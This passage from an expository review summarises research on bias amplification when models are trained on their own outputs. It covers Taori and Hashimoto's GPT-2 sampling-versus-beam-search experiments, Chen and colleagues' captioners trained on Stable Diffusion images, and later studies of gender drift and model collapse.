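Whether *δ* is small depends partly on how the model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto give an example similar to the one about people in heavy coats, using images of healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses. If most of the training labels are "nurse", a model that always gives the most likely answer labels every new image "nurse", which makes nurses an even larger majority in the next training set. If the model instead picks answers at random, in the same proportions as the training labels, the majority stays about the same size from round to round.

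More generally, if a model's predicted probabilities are within *δ* of the frequencies in its training data, sampling from those probabilities keeps its output frequencies within *δ* too. Always choosing the most likely answer does not guarantee this.

Giving the likeliest answer each time does not always cause instability, though. The dog classifier also did this and remained stable. Taori and Hashimoto's explanation is that classifiers that fit their training data perfectly tend to reproduce its label frequencies.

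They compared the two ways of choosing more directly with GPT-2, a small language model, by repeatedly training it on its own sentence completions. One version drew each word at random from the more probable options. The other used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation as a whole. The researchers counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random drawing and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

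The increase with beam search exceeded the theoretical limit. The researchers had estimated *δ* from the first model alone, and later models can have larger errors. Beam search did not amplify toxicity. An automatic classifier labelled about 23% of the original text as toxic, but the toxic share of the beam-search completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5% over the rounds.

### Training on generated images

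Chen and colleagues tested a different kind of feedback, in which only the images come from a model. They used the original captions from two datasets, COCO and the larger CC3M, as prompts for Stable Diffusion. They then replaced between 20% and 100% of the real images with the generated ones and trained new models on the resulting datasets.

Two captioning models, ClipCap and one called Transformer, were trained on COCO. The table gives their scores on LIC, which measures how much more a model's captions reveal about a person than human captions do.

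| Generated images in training | ClipCap, gender | ClipCap, skin tone | Transformer, gender | Transformer, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Every score is positive, so both captioners amplified bias at every setting. But gender amplification did not grow with the share of generated images, and for Transformer it was lowest when all the images were generated. Only ClipCap's skin-tone score rose overall. More than half of that rise came when the share of generated images went from 80% to 100%, the step where caption quality also dropped sharply.

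The results were similarly mixed for OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, which the researchers trained on CC3M. With more generated images, the gap between age groups in finding the right image for a caption widened, while the gap between lighter and darker skin tones stayed the same. Gender and age differences in how closely the model grouped images of similar people shrank. Half of the 12 comparisons showed no clear pattern.

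Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, the original datasets were already skewed, so equally skewed generated images would change little. COCO's validation images, for example, include 7,466 of men and 3,314 of women. Second, Stable Diffusion often blurred faces in pictures of several people, which may have made gender and age harder to learn.

Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest another reason. They found that Stable Diffusion added least to the existing skew when the prompts were training captions, and Chen and colleagues also used training captions as prompts. Many captions state the person's gender, and the generator usually follows them. Short prompts like those people often write might have produced training images with greater skew.

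These findings are consistent with the feedback-loop theory, which sets a limit on bias but does not predict that bias must grow. They do not fully test the theory, because the captioners learned from human-written captions at every setting, whereas the imSitu models learned from labels that earlier models had skewed. Chen and colleagues also replaced the images only once, so errors could not build up over several rounds.

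Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, trained Stable Diffusion on its own images for ten rounds, using a fixed set of captions without gender words, and then generated people in ten occupations. The share of women generally rose, even in occupations where women were already a large majority. This amplified the bias in those occupations, but it would reduce the bias in occupations with mostly men, at least at first, so a tendency to favour the majority cannot explain the change.

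The images had also become more saturated with each round. Hu and colleagues suspected that the model associated strong colours with women, so they repeated the experiment and reduced the saturation after every round. In most occupations, the proportions of women and men moved back towards those of the original model. A gradual change in an incidental feature such as colour can therefore alter the gender balance.

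*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar drift without any retraining. One model generated an image, another described it, and the description became the next prompt. Over repeated rounds, the people in the images tended to become younger and more often female.

Training language models repeatedly on their own output can also increase bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that, in experiments using a dataset of short biographies, bias increased before the standard measures of language quality had worsened much, so developers who monitored only those measures could miss it.
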